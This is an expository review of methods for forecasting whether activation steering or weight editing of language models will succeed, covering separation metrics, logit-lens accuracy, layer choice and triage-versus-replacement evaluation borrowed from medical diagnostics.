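# Validating cheap predictors of whether an interpretability intervention will work

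## Steering, editing and the case for a cheap predictor

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies the internal workings of trained neural networks. Some of its methods change something inside a language model in order to change its behaviour, for instance so that it refuses dangerous requests more often or flatters its users less. The two kinds of intervention are steering, which alters the numbers a model computes while it processes a text, and editing, which alters the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Both often fail, and checking whether an intervention worked usually takes far more computing than making it. Several researchers have therefore proposed predictors, measurements that take little computing and are meant to forecast where an intervention will succeed, so that they can be used before the full test.

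### What steering and editing change

A transformer, the usual type of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and an output matrix then converts it into a score for every token that could come next. The vectors along the way are the model's activations. Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector, so at any depth the model holds the sum of the original token vector and all the earlier layers' contributions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model used in many of these studies, the stream is 2,304 numbers wide and runs through 26 layers. Whatever a researcher adds to the stream at one layer also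 reaches the layers after it.

Steering relies on that property. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for an opposed prompt, such as "love" and "hate", and added the difference to the residual stream while the model generated text. One pair gives a noisy direction, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over many pairs. They made two copies of each two-option question about a behaviour, one ending in the letter of the answer that displays the behaviour and the other in the letter of the opposite answer. They recorded the activation at that final letter at a chosen layer, subtracted one copy's activation from the other's, and averaged the differences over all the questions.

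The result is a difference-of-means steering vector:

v = (average activation on examples with the behaviour) − (average activation on examples without it)

During generation, every activation h at the chosen layer becomes h + αv, where α is the steering strength. A negative α reverses the direction of steering. With a sycophancy vector at strength 2, Llama 2 produced an enthusiastic endorsement of eating nothing but dessert, while at strength −2 it produced a warning about sugar and calories in response to the same question. Making such a vector took less than five minutes on one GPU.

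A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies directions without labelled examples. It is an auxiliary network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual dictionary size at 16,000 to 65,000 entries for small models and up to 16 million for large ones. Each entry, called an SAE feature, has a detector, which measures how active the feature is in a given text, and a direction in the model's activation space. People or another language model label the features after training. To steer with a feature labelled "references to Paris", a researcher adds its direction at some strength α, as with a difference-of-means vector, and hopes the model will mention Paris more often.

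Editing leaves the activations alone and goes for a stored association. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) has the example of moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to New York. The best-known method, ROME (rank-one model editing), works on one weight matrix W in a middle layer. For a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, W receives an input vector k that represents the subject and turns it into an output vector from which later layers draw the completion. ROME first searches for an output vector that would make "New York" the completion. It then adds to W a rank-one matrix, which, as *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) sets out, is the product of one column a and one row b. The edited matrix gives

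W′k = Wk + a(b·k)

The added term is large for inputs that point along b and zero for inputs at right angles to it. This keeps the edit narrow, but it also makes the edit less reliable on rephrased questions, which may yield a rather different k. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that in GPT-J-6B, edits at higher layers kept working on the original wording, while accuracy on rephrasings fell roughly as the similarity between the two versions of k fell. Some newer editors leave the weights unchanged and store the change in a side module. *HoReN* (2026) calls these editors parameter-preserving.

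### Why success is uncertain and testing is expensive

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, measured how often steering works on three small open models. They counted a success only when the response both answered the prompt coherently and showed the intended concept. For example, with the prompt "What is machine learning?" and a vector for emojis, too little strength gives a plain definition, a suitable strength gives a definition with an emoji, and too much gives only a row of emojis. Over all the strengths they tried, between 11 and 23 per cent of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and on how they built the vector. That average includes poorly chosen strengths, so a well-tuned vector does better. But the tuning does not carry over from one concept to another, because the range of strengths that works shifts and changes width. On two of the models,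 vectors from a trained classifier (a probe) also needed strengths about twenty times those of difference-of-means vectors.

Other groups have found similarly uneven results. Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways of intervening on four models and found that success varied across features and models, and that successful interventions often made the text less coherent. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) documents that steering towards one behaviour can also disturb others. On some inputs, steering moves the target behaviour in the wrong direction.

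Researchers therefore search over settings such as strength and layer. In *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) generated responses to 10 instructions at 14 strengths for each concept, and had a language model grade every response on three scales. Testing one method at one layer took 140 responses per concept, or 70,000 for their 500 concepts. They tried only two layers in each of two models. A sweep of all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B would have taken 1.8 million responses per method. Fan and colleagues generated 1.4 million responses to cover 150 concepts, 50 prompts, two methods and three models.

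All of this is manageable for one concept on a small model, since it takes only 140 short responses. The compute required grows with the number of concepts and the size of the model, and it is also higher when a behaviour appears only in long responses. A predictor is therefore much more useful for screening thousands of SAE features than for testing one vector.

### Four decisions a predictor might inform

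"Will this intervention work?" covers at least four questions.

The broadest decision is whether to intervene on a given concept at all. The usual alternatives are to write a better prompt or fine-tune the model, and these are strong alternatives. On the 0-to-2 scale of Wu and colleagues, prompting averaged 0.894, difference-of-means steering 0.239 and SAE features 0.165. Once someone has decided to steer, they need a layer. Engineers mostly find one by trial and error or default to the middle of the model, according to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026). They also need a method, since a concept may be present in the activations in a form that a difference of means does not capture. Even after the vector, layer and strength are settled, steering may succeed on one prompt and fail on the next, and a system in use could in principle apply the vector only where it is likely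 to help.

One question compares concepts, another compares layers within one concept, another compares methods on one concept, and another compares prompts under one vector, so evidence on one does not settle the others. Billa first tested five dissimilar concept families. The proposed measurement tracked the effect of steering from layer to layer within each family but did not reliably rank the families. A strong correlation across concepts appeared only after Billa built new families with matched formats and numbers of answers. An engineer whose concepts are as mixed as the first set could use the measurement to choose a layer but would have little reason to trust it for choosing concepts.

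### Triage and replacement

What happens after the forecast matters just as much, and medicine has a settled vocabulary for it. *Comparative accuracy* (Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes three roles that a new diagnostic test can play beside an existing one. A replacement test takes the existing test's place. A triage test comes before the existing test, and only patients with a particular result go on to the existing one. An add-on test comes afterwards. The Ottawa ankle rules are a triage test. A doctor goes through a short checklist, and a patient with a negative result can skip the X-ray. A triage test may be less accurate than the test it precedes, provided it is cheap and misses few cases.

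Researchers can use a predictor of whether an intervention will work either for triage or as a replacement for the full test. In triage, they compute the predictor for every candidate and run the full test only on the promising ones. In replacement, they act on the predictor alone. The consequences of error are nearly opposite in the two cases. In triage, a false positive wastes one test, which then reveals the mistake, but a false negative removes a good candidate that nobody will look at again. In replacement, researchers act on a false positive because they run no test that could catch it.

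That error does the most harm when the intervention is a safeguard. Suppose a company adds a steering vector to keep a model from giving help with weapons. If the predictor wrongly forecasts success, the company deploys the model with a protection that does nothing, and staff who trust it may relax other precautions. If the predictor wrongly forecasts failure, the company loses an option and has to use another safeguard or run the test after all. That loss is real, but it is visible and usually recoverable. Doctors face a similar choice with "rule-in" tests, whose positive result confirms a disease. *Diagnosing ventilator-associated pneumonia (VAP) in UK NHS ICUs* notes that these tests need a low false-positive rate and matter most when the next test or treatment is dangerous.

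Triage and replacement also require different evidence. To check a triage test, Bossuyt and colleagues suggest concentrating on patients who test negative on it but positive on the existing test. The equivalent here is to run interventions that the predictor rejected. To check a replacement test, researchers need to compare it and the existing test against the same reference standard, on comparable cases and ideally the same ones. For steering, the existing test is usually a language model's grading of the responses, which is a proxy for human judgement. Such grading can agree closely with human judgement. The grader that Fan and colleagues used had a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.83 with three human annotators on a sample of 600 responses.

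### Terms from medicine

The *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), by the Biomarker Working Group of the US Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health, gives the standard definitions for measurements that guide treatment. In it, a biomarker is a defined characteristic measured as an indicator of a biological process or of the response to a treatment.

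A prognostic marker indicates how likely a patient is to have some later event, such as a relapse, regardless of treatment. A predictive marker identifies patients who are more likely than similar patients without the marker to benefit from, or be harmed by, a particular treatment. Some markers are both. For example, mutations in BRCA1 and BRCA2 help to forecast a second breast cancer, and they also identify women with ovarian cancer who are likely to respond to a class of drugs called PARP inhibitors. In everyday use, the word "predictor" covers both kinds of marker. A measurement may forecast steering success very well simply because it identifies concepts that are easy to induce in a model by any method, including prompting. Such a measurement would be prognostic and would not help in choosing between steering and prompting.

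A study in which every run is steered cannot separate the two possibilities. According to the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, the same is generally true of a study of patients on a single therapy. Interpretability researchers have an advantage over doctors because they can run the same prompt on the same model with steering, with a better instruction and with neither, whereas a patient goes through an illness once.

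A surrogate endpoint is a measurement taken after treatment that substitutes, in a trial, for how patients feel, function or survive. Lower LDL cholesterol, for example, stands in for fewer heart attacks and strokes. Timing separates surrogate endpoints from the markers above, and the same distinction applies to measurements in this field. A quantity that comes from the unsteered model, such as the one *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* aims for, resembles a biomarker that a doctor measures before prescribing. A quick test score from the steered model, such as its score on 50 multiple-choice questions, resembles a surrogate endpoint for its behaviour in open conversation. Panickssery and colleagues found a case where such a substitution failed, though with fine-tuning rather than steering. Training on multiple-choice questions about sycophancy did not carry over to open-ended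 answers. Fan and colleagues' predictor uses the model's internal states over the first few tokens after steering begins, so it is closer to a surrogate endpoint, even though it is measured early.

The glossary's remaining term, context of use, is a full statement of how and why someone will use a measurement. For example, a measurement might be used to choose 20 of 500 concepts for a full steering test on Gemma-2-2B, or to decide without further testing whether to rely on a refusal vector in a public product. Validating it for one purpose does not automatically validate it for the other.

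### Three statistics

Most published evidence for predictors is reported as one of three numbers. Pearson's r measures how closely the relationship between two quantities follows a straight line, on a scale from −1 to +1. Spearman's rho (ρ) is the same calculation on ranks, so it reaches +1 whenever a higher predictor value always comes with a higher outcome, even if the relationship is curved. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect sorting.

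We need to check whether each of these predictors ranks interventions by how well they work. Wu and colleagues found that difference-of-means vectors and probes were about equally good at detecting concepts in text, with average AUROCs of 0.942 and 0.940, but the vectors scored 0.239 at steering and the probes 0.098. SAE features chosen by AUROC detected concepts far better than those chosen by label alone (0.917 against 0.695) but steered slightly worse.

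## Predictors based on how well contrasting examples separate

The predictors that need the least compute reuse the activations that a researcher has already recorded to build a difference-of-means vector. They measure how cleanly the examples with the behaviour separate from those without it. If the behaviour has one clear direction in the model, steering the model along that direction should change the behaviour. These predictors need no extra runs of the model, so calculating them at every layer takes almost no compute.

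### Four measures and a worked example

Suppose the examples come in pairs, such as the same question with two different answers. In the i-th pair, let pᵢ be the activation for the example that shows the behaviour and qᵢ the activation for the one that doesn't. The steering vector v is the average of the differences pᵢ − qᵢ.

Directional agreement is the average cosine of the angle between each difference and the steering vector:

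agreement = average of (pᵢ − qᵢ)·v / (|pᵢ − qᵢ| |v|)

It equals 1 when all the pairs differ in the same direction, and it falls towards 0 when they differ in unrelated directions.

The discriminability index, d′, uses positions along the line that joins the two group means. Projecting every activation onto this line gives a set of positions P for the examples with the behaviour and a set Q for those without it. Then

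d′ = |mean(P) − mean(Q)| / √(½(var(P) + var(Q)))

When d′ is 1, the two means are one standard deviation apart, so the groups overlap heavily. When d′ is 5, the groups hardly overlap.

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the squared length of the steering vector with the spread inside the two groups:

signal-to-noise = |v|² / (total variance of the p's + total variance of the q's)

Total variance is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates, so spread in any direction lowers this ratio, whereas only spread along the line lowers d′.

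Probe accuracy is the share of examples that a trained linear classifier sorts into the correct group. The classifier can use whatever direction works best, which may differ from the direction of v.

The four predictors can give conflicting results on the same data. Suppose there are two questions and a model whose activations have two coordinates. On question 1 the activation is (4, 2) for the answer that shows the behaviour and (2, 2) for the other answer. On question 2 the activations are (0, −2) and (−2, −2). Both differences equal (2, 0), so v is (2, 0) and directional agreement is 1, the maximum. The line through the means is horizontal, so the projected positions are 4 and 0 with the behaviour and 2 and −2 without it. Each group has a variance of 4, so d′ = 2/√4 = 1. The second coordinate also has a variance of 4 in each group, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 4/(8 + 8) = 0.25. A probe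 that subtracts the second coordinate from the first gives 2 for both examples with the behaviour and 0 for both without it, so its accuracy is 100 per cent.

If we swap the two examples without the behaviour, (4, 2) is paired with (−2, −2) and (0, −2) with (2, 2). The swap does not change the group means, v, d′, the signal-to-noise ratio or probe accuracy. But the differences become (6, 4) and (−2, −4), whose cosines with v are 0.83 and −0.45, so directional agreement drops from 1 to 0.19. Braun (2025) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that directional agreement depends on how the examples are paired, which does not affect the steering vector.

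Probe accuracy is informative only on examples that were not used to train the probe. With more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate any two groups perfectly, even with random labels. Braun trained probes on 500 activations of each kind, from a model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and scored them on those same activations. The probes separated the two kinds even in datasets where steering barely worked. d′ has a milder version of this problem because the same activations are used to fix the line and compute the score, which makes d′ somewhat too high in small datasets.

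### Evidence from multiple-choice tests

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used 36 sets of two-option questions, each set about one trait or attitude of an AI assistant, such as a preference for small immediate rewards. For each set, they built a vector from 250 questions at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-chat, added it at strength 1, and tested it on 500 other questions. They measured the change in the logit difference, the model's score for the answer token that matches the behaviour minus its score for the other one. Steering raised this difference on average but lowered it on about a third of the questions, and that share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across the sets.

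Datasets with higher directional agreement had larger average effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired, and so did datasets with higher d′. In a longer write-up of these experiments, Braun reports that all these rank correlations were statistically significant.

Directional agreement may rank behaviours within one prompt format and still be a poor guide to which format to use. Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven prompt formats, some of which added an instruction or worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. These additions raised directional agreement, probably because the same extra text shifts every pair similarly, but no format steered clearly better than the others. However, all the test questions had the plain format, which may have favoured vectors built from it.

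Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) ran a much broader test in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. They used 38 multiple-choice datasets (26 on personas, 5 on truthfulness and 7 on safety) and six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They built the vectors and computed the predictors on half of each dataset, then measured steering on the other half. They defined steerability as the slope of the best-fit straight line for average logit difference against steering strength.

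Across all the models, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with steerability at r = 0.76, and within individual models r ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. Directional agreement did nearly as well, at 0.63 to 0.82, while two more elaborate geometric measures did worse. Each point in these correlations is one dataset at one layer, so the many points from the same dataset are far from independent.

A further analysis removed each dataset's average, leaving the variation between layers, which matters when choosing a layer. Pearson's r was 0.74 but Spearman's rho was only 0.56, which suggests that a few extreme layers account for much of the linear relationship. Another analysis removed each layer's average, leaving the variation between datasets, which matters when choosing what to steer. Pearson's r was 0.74 and Spearman's rho was 0.72.

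Bhattarai and Alhanai also offer an explanation for the correlation. They generated artificial activations that contained one known target direction and many interfering ones, then computed the mean difference as usual. Datasets with a higher signal-to-noise ratio tended to have a mean difference closer to the target direction (ρ = 0.91). Poor separation can therefore be a sign that the vector points the wrong way. But the simulation doesn't include output behaviour, so it can't be used to test whether a correctly aimed vector would have any effect.

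*The Geometric Canary* uses a related idea to rank whole models. It reports that the stability of the distances between texts, measured with task labels, predicted the steerability of 35 to 69 embedding models with ρ between 0.89 and 0.97. When stability was measured without labels, the correlation on real tasks was about 0.10. Embedding models turn text into vectors and don't generate text, so these results are weak evidence about chat models.

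### The length of the vector enters both sides

The figure of 0.76 may partly reflect the length of the mean difference, whose square is the numerator of the signal-to-noise ratio. Length also affects the measured steerability, because the intervention that Bhattarai and Alhanai define in their appendix adds the raw mean difference multiplied by the strength, without rescaling it to a standard length. A strength of 1 is therefore a bigger push in a dataset with a longer mean difference. For small pushes, the effect is roughly the length of the push times the model's sensitivity in that direction, so a longer mean difference raises the measured steerability even where sensitivity is the same.

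As a partial check, they correlated squared length alone with steerability on the persona datasets. In the Qwen and Gemma models, r was between 0.60 and 0.72, not far below the full ratio's 0.58 to 0.81, and in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model length alone predicted steerability better than the full ratio. In the two Llama models, length alone had almost no linear correlation with steerability (−0.03 and 0.12), although the rank correlations were 0.49 and 0.44. The full ratio reached 0.70 and 0.65.

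So length alone cannot account for the Llama results, though it may account for much of the rest. But the size of a push relative to the activations could still affect the Llama results. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer processes it, so a push's effect depends on this relative size, which is roughly what dividing squared length by variance gives. Repeating the analysis with every push scaled to the same relative size would show how much of the correlation remains.

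The 36 datasets of Braun and colleagues have a similar problem. Braun found that individual differences were of broadly similar length in all of them, but that differences pointing in conflicting directions cancelled out in the average. If all the differences have the same length L, the relationship is exact:

|v| = L × directional agreement

The typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. At strength 1, the datasets with low agreement therefore also received a weaker push, which an engineer could partly correct by tuning the strength. But the length of the push matters much less to the share of questions that move the wrong way, because that share depends only on the sign of each change. Directional agreement also predicted this share, which is better evidence that the direction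 matters.

### Choosing a layer

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, largely avoided the length problem by tuning the strength separately at each layer. They used d′ to choose which layer to steer. For five behaviours on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, they tried 22 layers at five strengths, or 110 steered runs per behaviour and model. They then asked how much of the best layer's improvement over the unsteered model they would have kept by testing only the layers with the highest d′.

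One use of d′ is to narrow down which layers to test. On multiple-choice questions, steering at the single layer with the highest d′ recovered a median of 83 per cent of the best improvement, with 5 runs instead of 110. Testing the three layers with the highest d′ and keeping the best recovered 97 per cent, with 15 runs.

For free text, Hundia and colleagues built new vectors from whole responses, and the result depended on which activations they used. With activations averaged over the response, the top layer recovered a median of 89 per cent and the top three 100 per cent. The medians were 80 and 99 per cent with the last token before the response, and 33 and 90 per cent with the last token of the response. Some cases fell well below these medians. For hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, using the last token before the response, the layer with the highest d′ scored 0.44 on a scale from 0 to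 1, while the best layer scored 0.97.

The main results compare d′ with a full sweep and with no steering, but not with the common default of a middle layer, so they don't show how much d′ improves on a simpler rule. Neighbouring layers often behave alike, so a fixed choice might also recover a good part of the improvement. The tests were also small, with 50 multiple-choice questions or 32 free-text prompts for each behaviour.

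The multiple-choice scores also allow a rough comparison between behaviours. For myopia (preferring immediate rewards), corrigibility and hallucination, peak d′ was about 5 to 10, and accuracy at the best layer rose by 0.48 on average. For sycophancy and survival instinct, peak d′ was about 1.7 to 2.5, and accuracy at that layer rose by 0.20 on average. Five behaviours are thin evidence, but the pattern agrees with the earlier correlations, and here the intervention strength was tuned.

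The authors also tried to use the same line to judge single outputs. They fed each steered answer back through the unsteered model and checked whether its activation fell on the behaviour's side of the line. *Predictable Steering*, an earlier workshop paper on one model by Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, had reported that this worked on multiple-choice datasets with high d′. The larger study confirmed this. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, was between 0.92 and 1.00 for the three behaviours with high d′ and between −0.07 and 0.30 for the other two. In free text the check was unreliable throughout. The check also requires the steered output, so it is not a forecast.

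### A null result in free text

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found no significant correlation between separation and how strongly the steered answers showed the intended trait. Bas and Novak built steering vectors at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B for 50 behaviours, including personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, writing styles, and impersonations of figures such as Marie Curie. GPT-4.1 graded the free-text answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the trait. Across the 50 behaviours, the correlation between separation and average trait score was r = −0.045. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so a true correlation near 0.76 is very unlikely in this setting.

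They describe the predictor in two ways, so it is unclear which quantity they correlated with trait scores. One passage defines it as the mean activation difference between positive and negative examples. Another defines it as the difference in trait expression between the two sets, which would be a gap between grades given to texts. If they used the activation difference, the null result means that longer steering vectors did not go with higher trait scores. If they used the difference in trait expression, it means that prompts which produced a starker contrast in the training texts did not yield vectors with higher trait scores. Neither version divides by the spread within the groups, so the result does not test d′ or the signal-to-noise ratio, and it does not test directional agreement either. The abstract's statement that "vector separation metrics do not predict steering success" is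 broader than what they tested.

| | Bhattarai and Alhanai | Bas and Novak |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Squared length of the mean difference, divided by variance within the groups | Raw difference in activations or in trait scores |
| Outcome | Slope of the logit difference as strength rises | Average trait score of steered answers |
| Format | Multiple choice | Free text, graded by a model |
| Training contrast | Same question, different answer | Prompts for and against the trait |
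| Models | Six, at many layers | Llama 3.1 8B, at layer 15 |
| Pearson's r | 0.76 | −0.045 |

The missing division by the variance could account for much of the gap. On the activation reading, both groups tested vector length alone in Llama 3.1 8B, and their linear correlations nearly match, at −0.03 for Bhattarai and Alhanai and −0.045 for Bas and Novak. Dividing by the variance raised Bhattarai and Alhanai's correlation to 0.70. However, the two groups' rank correlations for length alone were further apart, at 0.49 and −0.12.

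The choice of outcome measure also matters because an average trait score includes the model's behavior without steering, which a slope leaves out. A model that is already agreeable will score high on agreeableness even if the vector does nothing. Bas and Novak tried steering strengths from 1 to 20 and found that trait expression rose and then fell as strength increased, but they do not specify which strengths they averaged over.

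The way they built the vectors may have narrowed the range of the predictor. They contrasted prompts that asked for a trait with prompts that asked for its opposite or for neutral behaviour, and Braun and colleagues found that such instructions raised directional agreement without improving steering. If nearly every behaviour separates well under these prompts, separation varies too little to predict much. Some of the 50 behaviours also depend on knowledge as well as disposition. A "Marie Curie" direction does not supply facts about her life, however cleanly the examples separate. Steering towards public figures averaged 51.4 on trait expression, against 89.1 for prompting the same model.

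Free text alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because d′ did help Hundia and colleagues choose layers with free text. But they compared layers within a behaviour, whereas Bas and Novak compared behaviours at one layer. Settling this would require computing all four measures for a varied set of behaviours like these 50, tuning the strength for each behaviour, and comparing the measures with the change from the unsteered score.

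### Readable information that gives no control

All four measures use only activations at the chosen layer, so however well they measure separation, they cannot show whether later layers use the information that separates the examples. In the worked example, suppose the later layers compute the answer from the second coordinate alone. Adding the steering vector (2, 0) then has no effect on the answer, even though directional agreement is 1 and the probe is always right. A model may carry information that one task requires and another ignores. It may also carry the same information in several directions, and a probe may find one that later layers do not use.

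Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that separated contrasting prompts but did not control the answers they tested. The direction distinguished open gains and losses, such as a fall in the price of a share the owner still holds, from settled ones. In people, this difference affects how much risk they take next. The researchers built the direction from 756 matched pairs of prompts at layer 18, and it separated open from settled outcomes on new prompts, including some written by another language model. They then steered along it in 648 prompts that asked for a bet between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5. The median change in both answers was zero at every strength. The average bet rose slightly whether they steered towards "settled" or "open", but if the direction controlled betting, steering the opposite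 way should have reversed the change.

The direction did have some effect in a rougher side test, where Gemma had to label each outcome as open or settled. Steering towards "settled" raised the share of "settled" labels from 14.0 to 19.8 per cent, and steering the other way lowered it to 12.0 per cent. So steering slightly affected the judgement that the direction was about, but did not reliably affect the decision the researchers hoped to influence. They steered at only one layer, and another might have worked better.

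In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) tested more directly whether probe accuracy is a good way to choose layers. They used three speech recognition models that transcribe some groups of speakers less accurately than others. They trained probes at each layer to read a speaker's sex, age or accent, then steered the activations of the worse-served group towards those of the better-served one. If probe accuracy predicted how well steering works, steering at the layers with the most accurate probes should have reduced transcription errors the most.

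For sex in Whisper, an OpenAI speech model, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and steering benefit was 0.004. Probe accuracy peaked at layer 9, and steering worked best at layer 23. For age in HuBERT, another speech model, the correlation was 0.64, and the two peaks were one layer apart. Sex was much easier to read than age in all three models, so readability does not explain the stronger correlation for age in HuBERT. High readability may even have weakened the correlation for sex, because probe accuracy is little help in ranking layers when it is high at most of them.

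Their most striking failure came from a third model, Wav2Vec2. After steering from male towards female speech, the next layer's probe classified 99.9 per cent of male clips as female, up from 8 per cent, but the proportion of wrongly transcribed words rose slightly, from 36.76 to 36.88 per cent. By the last layer the probe's classifications were almost the same with and without steering, so the later layers had largely reversed the shift. In one Whisper configuration the shift persisted to the end of the encoder, the part of the model that processes the sound, yet the error rate fell by only 0.24 percentage points.

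This test is harder than most in language-model steering because Bourrel and colleagues wanted a change in the speaker's apparent group to reduce transcription errors, whereas someone steering for politeness wants more politeness. Safety uses can resemble this harder case. For example, an engineer might steer along a direction that detects harmful requests, hoping the model will refuse them, but high probe accuracy would show only that the model represents the harm.

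## Predictors based on the output layer, feature weights and first tokens

A trained probe can pick up information that the later layers ignore. Billa tries to avoid this by applying the model's own output matrix to the activations. If this already gives the right answer at some layer, steering at that layer should be able to change the answer.

### The Linear Accessibility Profile

The residual stream has the same width at every layer, so a researcher can apply the output matrix partway through the model and see which token would come out if the remaining layers did nothing. Interpretability researchers call this the logit lens. Billa's Linear Accessibility Profile turns it into a predictor:

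1. Collect prompts about one concept, each with a correct answer that is a single token, such as "Paris is the capital of" with the answer "France".
2. Run the unsteered model once on each prompt and record the activation h at the last token after every layer.
3. Apply the model's final rescaling step and its output matrix U to each recorded activation, which gives a score for every token.
4. At each layer, count how often the correct token has the highest score.
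5. Steer at the layer where this count peaks.

The main quantity, which we can call lens accuracy, is

A(layer) = share of prompts for which the correct token has the highest score in U · norm(h)

Gemma-2-2B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so random guessing scores almost zero. Billa advises against steering if the peak is below 0.05 and considers steering probably viable if the peak is above 0.1. The measurement adds about 10 per cent to the compute of an ordinary run. Steering at every layer of a 32-layer model would take about 30 times as much compute.

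To check the predictor, Billa picked one target answer per concept and built a difference-of-means vector d from prompts with that answer and prompts with other answers. Billa then added d to the other prompts and measured how much the target token's probability rose.

Billa's argument for the method treats the output step C as roughly linear:

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

On this view, steering adds C(d), the scores that the output matrix gives to the steering vector. Steering works if the target token scores highly in C(d). Where lens accuracy is high, activations already line up with the tokens they lead to, so the difference between two groups of activations should point at the target token.

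This approximation leaves out all the layers between the steered one and the output, so it is reasonable two layers from the end but doubtful at twenty. It also supports a slightly different predictor, the target's score in C(d). On three models, that score correlated with the effect of steering at ρ = 0.73 to 0.84, while lens accuracy, which does not use the steering vector, reached 0.86 to 0.90. Billa argues that this is because lens accuracy captures how the whole concept is organised in the output space. But lens accuracy also reflects whether the model knows the answers. On prompts that Gemma-2-2B answered correctly, lens accuracy at the best layer was between 0.47 and 0.95, depending on the concept family, but it never exceeded 0.17 on prompts the model got wrong.

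### How well the profile chooses a layer

Billa tested layer choice on five families of prompts: arithmetic, geography, sequences such as the days of the week, word changes such as opposites, and analogies. In Gemma-2-2B, lens accuracy was zero up to layer 15 in all five families and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Within each family, lens accuracy correlated across layers with the effect of steering (ρ = 0.72 to 0.87).

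Two quantities that both grow with depth will correlate whether or not one helps predict the other. The profile also records how strongly the later layers amplify a small random push. This sensitivity mostly falls with depth, and it correlated with steering about as strongly (ρ from −0.73 to −0.99). After Billa controlled for depth, the pooled correlation for lens accuracy was 0.51. The correlation remained significant in four families but not in geography.

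Steering at the layer with peak lens accuracy gave at least 99.7 per cent of the best possible effect in four families. In geography it gave 0.1 per cent, because lens accuracy peaked at the final layer, 25, while steering worked best at layer 22. A second comparison in the same paper excludes the final layer, where the lens gives anomalous readings, and lens accuracy then peaks at the best layer for steering in geography too.

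That comparison also includes a much simpler rule, always steering at the second-to-last layer. This rule gave 100 per cent of the best effect for sequences and analogies, 99.6 per cent for word changes, 92 per cent for arithmetic and 79 per cent for geography. So the profile is only a little better than a fixed late layer, though it is far better than the usual default of the middle layer, where steering had almost no effect in any family.

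Some researchers still choose layers by testing steering at each one. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this, then steers a block of five layers because the effect was spread over neighbouring layers. *Where to Steer* (2026) trains a network to choose a layer for each prompt, rather than using one layer per concept. The training labels come from finding the layer where steering each prompt works best, so those steering runs must be done before the network can be trained.

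### Ranking concepts and the floor effect

In the same five families, the correlation was only ρ = 0.18 (p = 0.54) when Billa used peak lens accuracy to compare concepts. Billa then built 25 matched families to remove differences, such as the number of possible answers, that can affect how far a probability moves. Each family has two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", and about 22 items per answer. Across the 24 families with steering results (23 on some models), peak lens accuracy correlated with the largest steering effect at ρ = 0.86 to 0.91 on five models.

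Part of this correlation is a floor effect, as Billa acknowledges. An invented data set of eight concepts illustrates the problem:

| Concept | Predictor | Steering effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.002 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| F | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| G | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| H | 0.50 | 0.15 |

The rank correlation is exactly zero among A to D and among E to H. Over all eight it is 0.76, because every concept in the lower half of the table scores higher on both measures than every concept in the upper half. Any two equal groups arranged like this give a rank correlation of about 0.75, even if the predictor is useless within each group. The 0.76 therefore doesn't help predict whether F will steer better than G.

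In Billa's results for Gemma-2-2B, 8 of the 24 families have a peak lens accuracy below 0.02 and a steering effect below 0.01. Restricting the analysis to families with a peak above 0.1 removes this floor:

| Model | ρ, all controlled families | ρ, families with a peak above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 (23 families) | 0.50 (9) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 (24) | 0.52 (12) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.86 (23) | 0.93 (10) |
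| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 (23) | 0.86 (13) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 (23) | 0.84 (14) |

Billa concludes that the relationship above the floor is moderate in smaller models and strong in larger ones. But the smallest model has the highest figure, and each figure is based on 14 families or fewer, so the effect of model size is unclear.

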